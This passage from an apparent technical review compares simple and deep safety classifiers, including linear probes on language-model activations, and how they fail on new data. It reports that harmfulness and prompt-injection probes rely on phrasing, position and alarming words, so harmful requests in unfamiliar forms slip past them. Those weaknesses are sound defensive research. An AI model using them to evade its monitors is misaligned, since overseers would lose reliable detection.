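| Test harmless sentences that contain alarming words | It flags them much more often than ordinary harmless sentences | Whether it reacts to the words or to the topic |
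| Train a program to predict which dataset a message came from | The program succeeds, and some datasets are much more harmful than others | Whether the classifier makes use of the source |

A baseline can be even simpler than n-grams. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes meant to detect malicious instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads. On the standard test, the probes had AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00. A logistic regression using only seven numbers that described the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts reached 0.91 to 0.98, with no information about their content. A high score on that test is therefore poor evidence that a probe detects malicious instructions.

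For the dataset test, a developer can first calculate how accurately a message's source predicts whether it is harmful. Suppose the training data combine 9,000 harmless instructions from one dataset, 9,000 harmful requests from another and 2,000 messages from a third that is half harmful. A rule based only on the source of each message would be 95% accurate. The developer then trains a program to identify the source from the text, using only harmless messages so that it can't succeed by recognising harm.

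Even if the program succeeds, the safety classifier may rely on something else. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) report that dataset shortcuts did not explain the drop in performance on unseen datasets in Fomin's earlier study. This is consistent with the failure of the seven remedies he tried.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether a classifier uses a cue by removing that cue from messages. A language model first proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of a certain word, and writes each as a short program. The method keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits messages to remove the pattern without changing the meaning, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's score falls. They tested RoBERTa and a similar network, BERT, both fine-tuned on the same data to judge whether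 one sentence contradicts or follows from another. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, so an operator can't tell from the training data alone which shortcuts a classifier has learned.

### Probes that fail on look-alike prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran most of these tests on probes that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They recorded the final-layer activations of each prompt's last token in open language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They then trained a support vector machine, another simple way to draw a boundary between two classes, on those activations.

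Probes tested on a held-out fifth of the data were more than 98% accurate for every combination of model and dataset. Naive Bayes on single words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Even probes on a model's first layer, where it has barely begun to combine the words, reached 94% to 98%. The probes could therefore have achieved these results without recognising harm.

The researchers then trained probes on one harmless dataset, Alpaca, and one harmful dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on datasets not used in training. The probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of the harmless instructions in Dolly. But they caught at most 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench, and some caught almost none. Using a larger language model did not reliably improve detection. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training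 data, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 42% of AdvBench, while the probe on Llama 3.1 70B caught 17%.

Wang and colleagues report accuracies rather than AUCs, so a badly placed threshold could explain part of the collapse. It can't easily explain all of it, because in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged HarmBench's harmful requests less often than Dolly's harmless ones. One likely reason is that the harmful training prompts were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions. HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of instructions, so a probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would classify their requests as harmless.

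To separate form from content, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o reword these harmless copies. For probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless class, the results were:

| Share classified correctly | Harmful original | Harmless copy, same form | Harmless copy, reworded |
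|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The probes flagged roughly two thirds to four fifths of the harmless copies that kept the original form, but few of the reworded ones. Across all the datasets in this experiment, they flagged 63% to 92% of the copies that kept the form. Replacing the support vector machine with logistic regression or a small neural network made little difference. Both also scored 99% on the original data and about 23% to 30% on the copies.

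The probes also reacted to alarming words. On harmless prompts such as "How to kill a Python process", they had false-positive rates of 40% to 80%.

#### A probe can rely on form and still detect content

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn surface patterns instead of harmfulness. Their experiments show that the probes rely strongly on these patterns, but the probes' scores may still contain some information about content.

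Suppose a probe starts each prompt at −3, adds 4 points if it is phrased like the harmful training examples, adds 2 if its content is harmful, and flags any prompt that scores above 0. A harmful prompt in the familiar form scores 3 and its harmless copy scores 1, so the probe flags both. A harmful prompt in an unfamiliar form scores −1, so the probe misses it, and an ordinary request scores −3. Within each form, the probe ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one, but an experimenter who looked only at accuracy would see both of the failures that Wang and colleagues found.

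Their own figures suggest something similar. If form alone determined the verdict, the probes would flag the copies about as often as the originals, around 99% of the time. But they didn't flag 8% to 37% of the copies, so replacing the content changed some verdicts. The probes could have been detecting harmfulness, or just alarming words. The AUC between the originals and their copies would help settle which, as would the share of harmful originals that the probes still catch after rewording.

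Kale and Vishwanath tested their probes by comparing each malicious case with a harmless twin, the same point in the same task without the malicious text. The standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the twins, although they still tended to score malicious cases higher (AUC 0.87). The researchers then added harmless twins and harmless texts with similar formatting to the training data. False alarms on the twins fell to 17%, and the AUC rose to 0.98. Part of the gain came from a new method of fitting the probes, but probes fitted this way on the old data still flagged 59% of the twins. The language models were unchanged, so their activations must already have contained the information that the improved probes used.

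Wang and colleagues also argue that language models understand harmfulness even if the probes don't use that understanding. When they asked three models directly whether a prompt was safe, each answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. But these prompts came from the original versions of Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, where alarming words help a lot in telling harmful prompts from safe ones. The harmless copies would have been a better test of understanding.

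Adding an instruction to classify the user's message can nevertheless make a probe more accurate. David and Fomin did this and read the activations at the end of the instruction. In leave-one-dataset-out tests, AUC rose by up to about four points on average, with improvements in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. On Llama and Gemma, probes ranked messages about as well when the instruction offered a choice between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" as when it named the real categories. The wording evidently changes which information a probe can extract, although David and Fomin don't claim that the probes then detect harm itself.

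### When alarming words appear on both sides

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a dataset in which alarming words don't reveal the label. It has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones that reuse the same words. For example, the harmless prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" has the harmful counterpart "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, keeping each harmless type with its harmful counterparts, and tested each probe on a group it wasn't trained on.

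For a second test, Tsatsos trained the probes on all of XSTest and applied them to OR-Bench, which contains 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 that sound harmful but aren't. The text-only classifier in the table, the best of the study's text-based methods, is a logistic regression on runs of three to five characters.

| | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
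| Text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | not given |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

On XSTest the probes beat the text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20, which is good evidence that they use more than the visible words. On OR-Bench their advantage was 0.20 for the largest model but only 0.03 for Llama, where the margins of error overlapped. The text-only classifier was also at a disadvantage because it had no pretraining and had to learn its vocabulary from only 450 prompts.

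The probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, 29% to 42% of the alarming but harmless prompts, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The false positives on the alarming prompts therefore come from something specific to those prompts, such as their vocabulary or sensitive topics. Some of the prompts may also be mislabelled, since the labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process.

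According to Tsatsos, the 2026 version of Wang and colleagues' paper shows that both probes and word-count classifiers failed on new data. The 2025 version reports naive Bayes results only for held-out data from the training datasets, so it doesn't show whether probes or word-count classifiers do better on new data. The OR-Bench results favour the probes, but for some language models the difference is too small to make the choice obvious.

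Operators sometimes replace the underlying language model and keep the probe. Tsatsos applied each probe, unchanged, to two later models built from the same base, and its AUC fell by no more than 0.015 on either test. But on the versions trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. After changing models, operators should repeat the test on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, even if AUC has barely changed.

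### Language models and offensive words

General language models that developers prompt to moderate comments have the same weakness. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, tested eleven of them, now several generations old, on comments from news sites. Every model flagged harmless comments more often when they contained offensive words. Larger models generally had lower false-positive rates than smaller ones from the same group.

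Offensive words don't explain every mistake. About half of the comments that GPT-4o wrongly flagged across three datasets contained none. GPT-4o still had a much lower error rate on comments without offensive words, because they outnumbered comments with offensive words by more than five to one. But an operator who only told the model to tolerate swearing would leave about half of the wrong flags in place.

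Some of the remaining errors seem to come from topics. The researchers prompted the models to describe who might have written a comment and in what situation. For comments that a model had wrongly flagged, the scenarios focused more on politics, conspiracy and debate than for comments it had correctly passed. Because a model may generate such a scenario without having used it in the original decision, the researchers also put topic cues in front of comments and found that these changed the false-positive rate. New users who argue about politics more than the old ones did could be wrongly flagged more often, even if they never swear.

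### Training the shortcut away

The most direct fix is to add examples that contradict the shortcut. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected identity terms. Because toxic comments tended to be short, the researchers balanced the data separately for comments of different lengths. Differences between terms in the false-positive rate fell by 29% but did not disappear, while AUC on ordinary comments stayed at 0.96. Adding the same number of random passages did not reduce the differences. The fix took little work because the researchers could assume that encyclopedia text was harmless, and 99.5% of a sample of 1,000 passages was.

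Training examples that reduce one kind of error can increase another on new data. When Kale and Vishwanath tested their retrained probes in applications absent from training, false alarms on the harmless twins fell from 70% to 6%. But at the default threshold, the probes also caught fewer of the malicious instructions that had no special formatting, 58% instead of 95%. The retrained probes ranked those cases slightly better than the old ones did, so a lower threshold could recover some of the loss.

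#### Invariant risk minimisation

Adding counterexamples requires the developer to know what the shortcut is. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to avoid that. The developer divides the training data into environments, such as different forums, and the training process looks for cues that work equally well in all of them. It minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

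where Φ is the classifier's raw score, Rₑ is its average loss in environment e (a measure of how wrong its predictions are), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number w multiplies all the scores. Suppose that mentions of a group match the toxic label 80% of the time on one forum and 90% on another. A classifier that relies on those mentions would do better with more extreme scores on the second forum and less extreme ones on the first. No single scale suits both, so at least one slope differs from zero and the penalty rises. A cue that is equally reliable on both forums avoids the penalty.

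Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) tried the method on toxicity classification in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, using comments from news sites. They built two training environments, where mentions of a group matched the toxic label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, and a test set where they matched only 10% of the time. The classifier was a logistic regression on sentence representations from a pretrained network.

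| Accuracy on the reversed test set | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Comments about Black people | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Comments about Muslims | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| Comments about LGBTQ people | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Comments about neurodiverse people | 63.0% | 62.5% |

Half of the comments were toxic, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Adragna and colleagues estimated that a classifier that completely ignored the shortcut could reach 80%. They chose the training settings partly based on results from the reversed test set, so the reported gains are probably larger than an operator would get. On data like the training data, the method lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

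The "invariant" cue that the method found appears to have been another shortcut, comment length. To see what the classifier was using, the researchers represented each comment by either the sum or the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for word meanings. Only the sum grows with the length of the comment, and accuracy on the reversed set was 62% with the sum and 50% with the average. Length was about equally predictive in both training environments, so the penalty didn't remove it, but it would be of little use on a service with a tight character limit.

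#### Later attempts

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested invariant risk minimisation on book reviews, news articles and film plots instead of toxic comments. They created shortcuts in three ways and reversed them in the test data. Invariant risk minimisation outperformed ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 7 to 58 points, but scored 2 to 12 points lower on data like the training data. The training environments were built to expose the shortcut. Earlier studies they review found little or no advantage when the environments were naturally occurring groups of texts.

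Other methods also need some data in which the cue and the label don't always occur together. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) used training comments in which mentions of women always coincided with toxicity, plus some in which the two were independent. Training the network to represent them separately reduced accuracy less than ordinary training on resampled data did. Ravuru and Srivastava grouped comments by whether they contained each pattern they had confirmed, then retrained the network's last layer on a balanced mixture of the groups. On a public set of news-site comments, accuracy for the worst-served group was 70.1%, which still means errors in about three of every ten comments. This matched the accuracy of an earlier method that needs people to record which identities each comment mentions.

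An operator with messages from several forums could apply invariant risk minimisation, with each forum as an environment. But if "gay" appears mostly in abuse on all of them, the classifier will still rely on the word as a cue for abuse, and the operator will need harmless messages from the new users to correct this.

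## What theory predicts for simple and complex classifiers

Having few trained weights limits a classifier's ability to learn shortcuts, but also its ability to learn anything else. Learning theory can't predict which effect will be larger for a particular group of new users. It does identify the quantities that determine which is larger, and an operator can estimate some of them.

### A bound on the error in the new population

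Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a developer who has labelled messages from one population and mostly unlabelled ones from another. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on existing users' email and applied to a new user. They proved an upper limit on the classifier's error rate in the new population:

ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

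P is the training population, Q is the new population, and h is the classifier. The developer chose h from a class, meaning all the classifiers that a given design can produce with different weights.

- ε_P(h) is the error rate in the training population. This is the true rate and not the rate on the training examples, so a developer has to estimate it from held-out data.
- ½ d(P, Q) is the divergence term. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some share of messages, and that share can differ between the populations. The term is the largest such difference that any pair produces.
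- λ is the joint error. For each classifier in the class, add its error rates in the two populations. The joint error is the lowest total.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest total error rate across the two populations. In the new population, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there is at most ½ d(P, Q) higher than in the training population. In the training population, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Adding these terms gives the bound.

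Linear probes on a language model are a subset of the classifiers that fine-tuning the same model can produce, because fine-tuning could leave the lower layers unchanged. This smaller class can't have a larger divergence term, since it has fewer pairs of classifiers to compare. But its lowest achievable error on the training population and its joint error can both be higher, because it may exclude the best classifier. A class of networks flexible enough to identify which population almost any message came from has a divergence term close to 1, and the bound then allows any error rate.

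Estimating the divergence from a sample of messages adds a further margin to the bound, which depends on the class's VC dimension (the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way). For a weighted sum, the VC dimension equals the number of trained weights, counting the constant. With a million unlabelled messages from each population and 95% confidence, Ben-David and colleagues' formula gives a margin of about 0.10 for a rule that weighs 20 words. For a probe with 4,097 weights, the margin is 1.38, which makes the bound useless because no error rate can exceed 1. The probe might still work very well, and could even make fewer errors than the 20-word rule, because the bound only limits how high the error rate can be.

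### Two cues

A hypothetical example shows how simplicity can help and how the bound can be misleading. Half of all messages are harmful, and a classifier can use two cues. The stable cue agrees with the correct label 80% of the time, both in training and among the new users. The shortcut cue agrees 95% of the time in training but only 50% of the time among the new users. Given the correct label, the two cues are independent.

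A model fitted to both cues learns that the stable cue changes the odds of harm by a factor of 4 (80/20) and the shortcut by a factor of 19 (95/5), so it follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree. Its accuracy is therefore 95% in training and 50% among the new users. A rule that uses only the stable cue is 80% accurate in both groups. A simpler rule helps only if it leaves out the shortcut. A developer who chooses a single cue by its training accuracy will choose the shortcut, and that rule's accuracy also falls from 95% to 50%.

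The bound can be worked out exactly here:

| Cues available | Training-population error | Divergence term | Joint error | Bound | Actual error among new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5% | 27% | 40% | 72% | 50% |
| Stable cue only | 20% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Shortcut only | 5% | 0% | 55% | 60% | 50% |

Removing either cue lowers the error bound to 60%, although the stable cue alone gives the right answer 80% of the time and the shortcut alone does no better than chance. With both cues available, the bound is higher for the more accurate rule, at 87% for following the stable cue and 72% for following the shortcut.

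The divergence term is still informative. The cues disagree on 23% of the training messages and 50% of the new ones, and an operator can measure that without labels. The 27-point increase is a warning that the new messages differ from the training messages, but it doesn't show which cue stopped working.

A small divergence doesn't guarantee good performance either, as the shortcut-only row shows. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports the same problem on three image benchmarks with built-in shortcuts, where most existing methods for adapting to a new population did poorly and some did worse than ordinary training. Methods that only make the old and new inputs look alike can do so by matching the shortcut.

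In practice, a trained model may use both cues to some extent. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a task in which an object's shape determines the label and its colour is a shortcut whose link to the label reverses in the test data. When colour matched the label 98% of the time in training, accuracy on the reversed data fell to 14%. Following colour alone would have given 2%, so the model must have made some use of shape. A model restricted to shape stayed near 85% throughout.

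### Why simple rules lose so little

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, found that simple rules often aren't much less accurate than complex classifiers. If they were, their stability would hardly matter. His program, 1R, tries each attribute of a dataset separately and keeps the one that best classifies the training examples. Over 16 datasets, 1R's rules were on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than the decision trees built by C4, a leading program at the time. Without two of the datasets, the gap was 3.1 points. On one of those two, 1R's rule was right 67.6% of the time and C4's tree 99.2%. *In Defense of C4.5*, a reply to Holte, argues that even the small differences are significant.

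Holte split each dataset at random, so his results don't show how either method performs on a new population, but they do show how easily a rule based on one attribute can go wrong. Two of the datasets had an attribute that identified every example uniquely, as a patient's name would. Although a rule based on it would be as simple as possible, it would classify the training examples perfectly and fail on new ones, so Holte deleted the attribute by hand. He also calculated that if 1R always picked the attribute that worked best on the test data, its average gap to the trees would shrink to 2.1 points. That figure is optimistic, but it suggests that more of 1R's shortfall came from choosing the wrong attribute than from using only one.

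Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, gives a reason why simple rules do so well. The first few steps in fitting a model capture the largest patterns, so each later step has less left to gain. He compared linear discriminant analysis, a weighted sum dating from the 1930s, with the best published result on each of ten randomly chosen datasets. The weighted sum achieved 85% to 100% of the best result's improvement over always guessing the most common class.

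Hand then argues that coarse patterns are more likely than fine ones to persist when the population changes. His main example is 92,258 personal loans that a British bank made between 1993 and 1997. He fitted a weighted sum and a decision tree to 2,500 early customers and applied both to later ones. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to shrink around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so the bank couldn't have known which early customers would repay until about when that customer arrived. The tree would therefore have begun to lose its advantage just as the bank started using it. Hand reports that the lead shrank, not that it reversed, so this is evidence that complexity can stop helping, but not that it does harm.

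#### Restraint matters more than the number of weights

Friedman's *Comment* (2006), published with Hand's article, objects that a small difference in accuracy can be a large proportional difference in errors. In more than half of Hand's ten datasets, the weighted sum made at least 45% more errors than the best method, and in one it made nearly six times as many. Friedman's example is a post office, which pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail if its zip-code reader makes twice as many errors. Hand's *Rejoinder* accepts the example but replies that handwritten zip codes probably change little over time. The language of a platform's users changes much more.

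Friedman also sees no reason to expect older methods to be less affected by a changing population, which bears on the choice between a simple classifier and a deep one. Nearly all modern methods have a setting that limits how closely they fit the training data, a technique called regularisation. A developer can turn it up until a complex model captures only the coarse patterns.

Adding another stable cue to the invented case shows what such a limit can achieve. There are now two stable cues, each right 80% of the time, and the same shortcut. Together the stable cues change the odds by a factor of 16, which is still less than 19, so a fitted model follows the shortcut even when both stable cues contradict it. The alternative is to give all three cues equal weight and follow the majority:

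| | Accuracy in training | Accuracy among new users |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 95.0% | 50% |
| Equal weights | 94.4% | 80% |

Both models use the same three cues, but the one with fitted weights scores 0.6 points higher in training and 30 points lower among the new users. A developer who chose between them by cross-validation on the training population would pick the fitted weights. Friedman argues more generally that when the population may change, the usual ways of choosing a model constrain it too little, so developers should constrain it more than those methods suggest. Hand quotes a practitioner who warned against letting any one variable dominate, because its relationship to the outcome might change.

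### Few labels

A complex classifier needs more examples to estimate its weights accurately. Tian (2024), in lecture slides on learning across populations, gives a bound similar to Ben-David and colleagues', with a separate term for the error due to learning from a limited sample. This term is proportional to √(V/n), where V is the VC dimension and n is the number of labelled examples. For the same number of labels, it is about 14 times as large for the probe with 4,097 weights as for the 20-word rule. To make the terms equal, the probe would need about 195 times as many labels as the rule.

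This is again a worst case, and in practice the advantage of having few weights can disappear quickly as training examples are added. An earlier image study by Kornblith and colleagues found that linear probes could beat fine-tuned networks with very few examples, but fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class. Those tests used new images from the training population. In a different population, fine-tuning might need more examples to overtake linear probes, or might never overtake them.

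### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Changing all of a network's weights can make it worse on data unlike its training data, even when there are plenty of labels. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains the mechanism with a simple linear network, and a small numerical example can show how it applies to a safety classifier.

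Let x₁ count insults common in the training population and x₂ count insults from a dialect that appears only among the new users, so x₂ is 0 in every training message. Both kinds are equally harmful, so the correct score is x₁ + x₂. The pretrained network computes a feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the classifier multiplies it by a weight v, which starts at 0.

A linear probe changes only v. It reaches v = 1 and scores both kinds of insult correctly, including the kind absent from training. Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together and stops when their product is 1, at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. It never changes b₂, because x₂ is always zero in training. The fine-tuned network scores the training population correctly but gives a dialect insult a score of 0.79 instead of 1. If the developer first trains the probe and then fine-tunes from v = 1, fine-tuning has no error to correct and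 leaves the feature intact.

Kumar and colleagues tested all three methods on image datasets, with ten tests on shifted data:

| Average accuracy | Training population | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probe first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Probes beat fine-tuning in eight of the ten tests. In the other two, the new images were close copies of the original dataset, and on one of them fine-tuning scored 92.3% and the probe 82.7%. The gap was largest when the networks were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, where probes scored 79.7% and fine-tuned networks 55.5%. Stopping fine-tuning early did not close the average gap, even when the researchers used the shifted data to decide when to stop.

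The evidence that feature distortion causes the gap is weaker than the evidence that the gap exists. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of training-population images by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. This difference is in the predicted direction but small, so distortion may not fully explain the gap.

The result also depends on good pretrained features. When the researchers used an older, weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning could do better than probing on shifted data too. In the insult example, a network that had never learned the dialect would start with b₂ = 0, and no value of v would help the probe recognise the new insults.

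### Why the more accurate classifier often stays ahead

In the two-cue case, the classifier with the best score in training does worst among the new users. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this is unusual, at least for images. They trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and nearest-neighbour methods to large networks, and tested each on its original dataset and on shifted data. When they rescaled the two accuracies and plotted them against each other, the models lay close to a straight line. The line explained at least 94% of the variation in nine of the ten main comparisons. All the models lost accuracy on most of the shifted data, but those that did better on the original data usually did better on the shifted data too. Logistic regression followed the same line as the deep networks, so being simpler did not make it more robust.

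Ben-David and colleagues' bound can guarantee that the two error rates are close when the populations are similar. It doesn't predict this pattern, because it can't guarantee that one error rate will determine the other when the populations are very different.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that does produce a line. Each class is a round cloud of points, and the shift moves the centres of the clouds and changes their spread. If part of the movement is in a random direction, unrelated to how the classifier works, then with many input dimensions

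Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ c × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy to a number of standard deviations and c is the same for every classifier. With c = 0.7, a classifier that was 80% accurate falls to 72% and one that was 95% accurate falls to 88%. The better one stays ahead.

The two-cue case violates the assumption about direction because the shift affects the cue that the classifier weighs most. Which of the two arguments holds therefore depends on whether a new population changes cues at random or mainly changes those the classifier relies on. If the training data came from a keyword search, the shift probably affects the classifier's main cues, because the search terms can be much rarer in ordinary harmful messages.

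On real datasets too, models that are more accurate in the training population are not always more accurate outside it. Models that were all about 95% accurate on tissue slides from the hospitals in their training data ranged from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new hospital. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports real data on which better accuracy in the training population went with worse accuracy outside it. In such cases, a developer who selects models only by their accuracy in the training population will miss those that are most accurate outside it.

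#### What broad pretraining adds

A deep network's pretraining data may also include the new users' language. In Miller and colleagues' cloud model, pretraining data can contain information about the direction of the shift, which could put a pretrained network above the line. In their experiments, networks pretrained on a large photo collection were more accurate on both old and new data. On satellite images, they stayed on the same line as networks without pretraining, but on wildlife photographs from new cameras they followed a different line. The researchers suggest this is because the photo collection showed animals from more angles than the wildlife training set did, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly overhead.

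Broad pretraining doesn't remove shortcuts, though. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning two broadly pretrained image-and-text models on examples with misleading cues. As the share of such examples in the fine-tuning data grew, the models became more accurate on examples with unfamiliar kinds of misleading cues but less accurate on ordinary examples, apparently because they had been using shortcuts to get some of those right.

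### Classifiers that model the whole message

Two classifiers with the same number of weights can differ greatly in how much they rely on a shortcut. Logistic regression and most neural networks learn only what separates the labels. Generative classifiers, such as naive Bayes, learn what messages with each label look like. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) built generative classifiers from modern networks in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*.

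Their explanation is that an ordinary classifier stops learning from most examples once a shortcut classifies them correctly. A generative classifier has to predict every word of the message, so it keeps learning about the rest of the content. They tested this on CivilComments, a set of news-site comments labelled for toxicity, with two versions of the same network trained from scratch. They also measured accuracy for the worst-served group, where groups combine the identity mentioned with the label:

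| | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Generative classifier | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Accuracy for the worst-served group rises a lot, but average accuracy also falls a lot. If that group consists of toxic comments, part of the gain could come from flagging more comments overall. The best ordinary method tested on this dataset had 90.1% average accuracy and 58.1% for the worst group, which many operators would prefer. The generative classifiers also did best on the shifted data in four image benchmarks, and on the original data in three of them. None of the networks was pretrained, so the results may not carry over to guard models.

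Li, Kumar and Pathak then compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, which is generative, on artificial data. Both classifiers use a weighted sum of their inputs. The data had one reliable cue, one shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and 1,024 irrelevant inputs. Linear discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression kept relying on it until it had seen thousands. When the researchers made the reliable cue noisier, linear discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both old and new data.

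Generative classifiers favour whichever cue is most consistent in training. In the two-cue case that is the shortcut, so naive Bayes would rely on it too. *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) likewise warns that a generative classifier can learn shortcuts specific to its training sources, and adds a separate step to suppress them. The text version also needs more computation because it has to process each message once for every possible label.

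### When a simpler classifier should hold up better

These arguments suggest five conditions that an operator can check before choosing between a simple and a complex classifier. The more of these conditions hold, the more likely the simpler classifier is to perform well.

| Condition | Why it favours the simpler classifier | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Labels are few | A classifier with many weights fits accidents of a small sample | Train both on samples of increasing size and find where the complex one overtakes |
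| The training data contain many shortcuts that the simpler classifier can't use | It loses little of value by ignoring them | Compare both on a source left out of training |
| Its cues occur in both populations and mean the same thing | It has something to work with, and its weights still apply | Count the new messages that contain the cues, then label a sample of them |
| The harm is visible in those cues | The joint error is low | Fit the simpler classifier to labelled messages from both populations; if it still does badly, no choice of weights will work |
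| For a probe, the frozen features cover the new users | Fine-tuning has good features to damage, and the probe can use them as they are | Train a probe on labels from some new users and test it on others |

Sabadin and colleagues' keyword list fails the third condition for romanised Hindi, no matter how few parameters it has. Any rule that looks for alarming words fails the fourth condition on "Don't tell your mum about our chats", which contains none. A probe could meet both conditions if the language model's activations reflect the earlier conversation. It should then perform better than a fine-tuned network if the new users differ a lot from the old ones, and worse if they are nearly the same.

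## What happened when simple and deep classifiers were compared on new data

Researchers can compare classifiers by their scores on new data or by how far those scores dropped from the original test, and the two methods can produce different rankings. If a deep network falls from 90 to 70 and a keyword list falls from 60 to 55, the network has dropped more but is still the better classifier. An operator should choose by the score on new data. The size of the drop mainly shows how much the original test overstated a classifier's performance on that data.

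Few studies changed only the users between training and testing. Most changed the dataset, the group being attacked, the length of the text or the source of the images, so their results are indirect evidence of how classifiers perform on new users.

### Hate speech classifiers on other datasets

Hate speech researchers ran many of these comparisons between 2018 and 2021. They trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on another, which usually changes the users, topics and labelling rules at once, and often the platform too.

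Yin and Zubiaga reviewed about a dozen such studies, and every type of classifier did much worse on datasets it wasn't trained on. The simpler classifiers were logistic regression and support vector machines on n-grams, and fastText, a shallow network built on word vectors. They generally scored lower than deep networks on both their own dataset and others, but there were exceptions, especially on other datasets. For some pairs of training and test datasets, logistic regression beat an LSTM (a network that reads words in order), a support vector machine beat both an LSTM and BERT, and fastText beat BERT.

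Depth without broad pretraining seems to have helped little. A 2018 network outperformed earlier models on six datasets when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. When tested on other datasets, it lost more than 30 points of macro F1, more than a plain LSTM lost. BERT, which was pretrained on a large body of general text, lost between 2 and 30 points in a study of four datasets. These figures come from different datasets, so the comparison is rough. Yin and Zubiaga found just four studies that compared a variety of models on the same data, and they advise caution about ranking the models.

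In *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models*, Fortuna, Soler Company and Wanner (2021) reduced the labels in nine public datasets to two and trained BERT, a related network called ALBERT, fastText and a support vector machine, according to the summary in *LLMs and Finetuning* (2023). BERT and ALBERT tended to do best on datasets they hadn't been trained on. A classifier's score on its own dataset was among the most important predictors of its score on others, much as Miller and colleagues found for images.

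The label also mattered. Classifiers for "toxic", "offensive" or "abusive" messages transferred better than classifiers for hate speech. Swearing is visible in the words, but datasets define hate speech differently. Part of the loss on hate speech is therefore concept shift, which no choice of model can fix.

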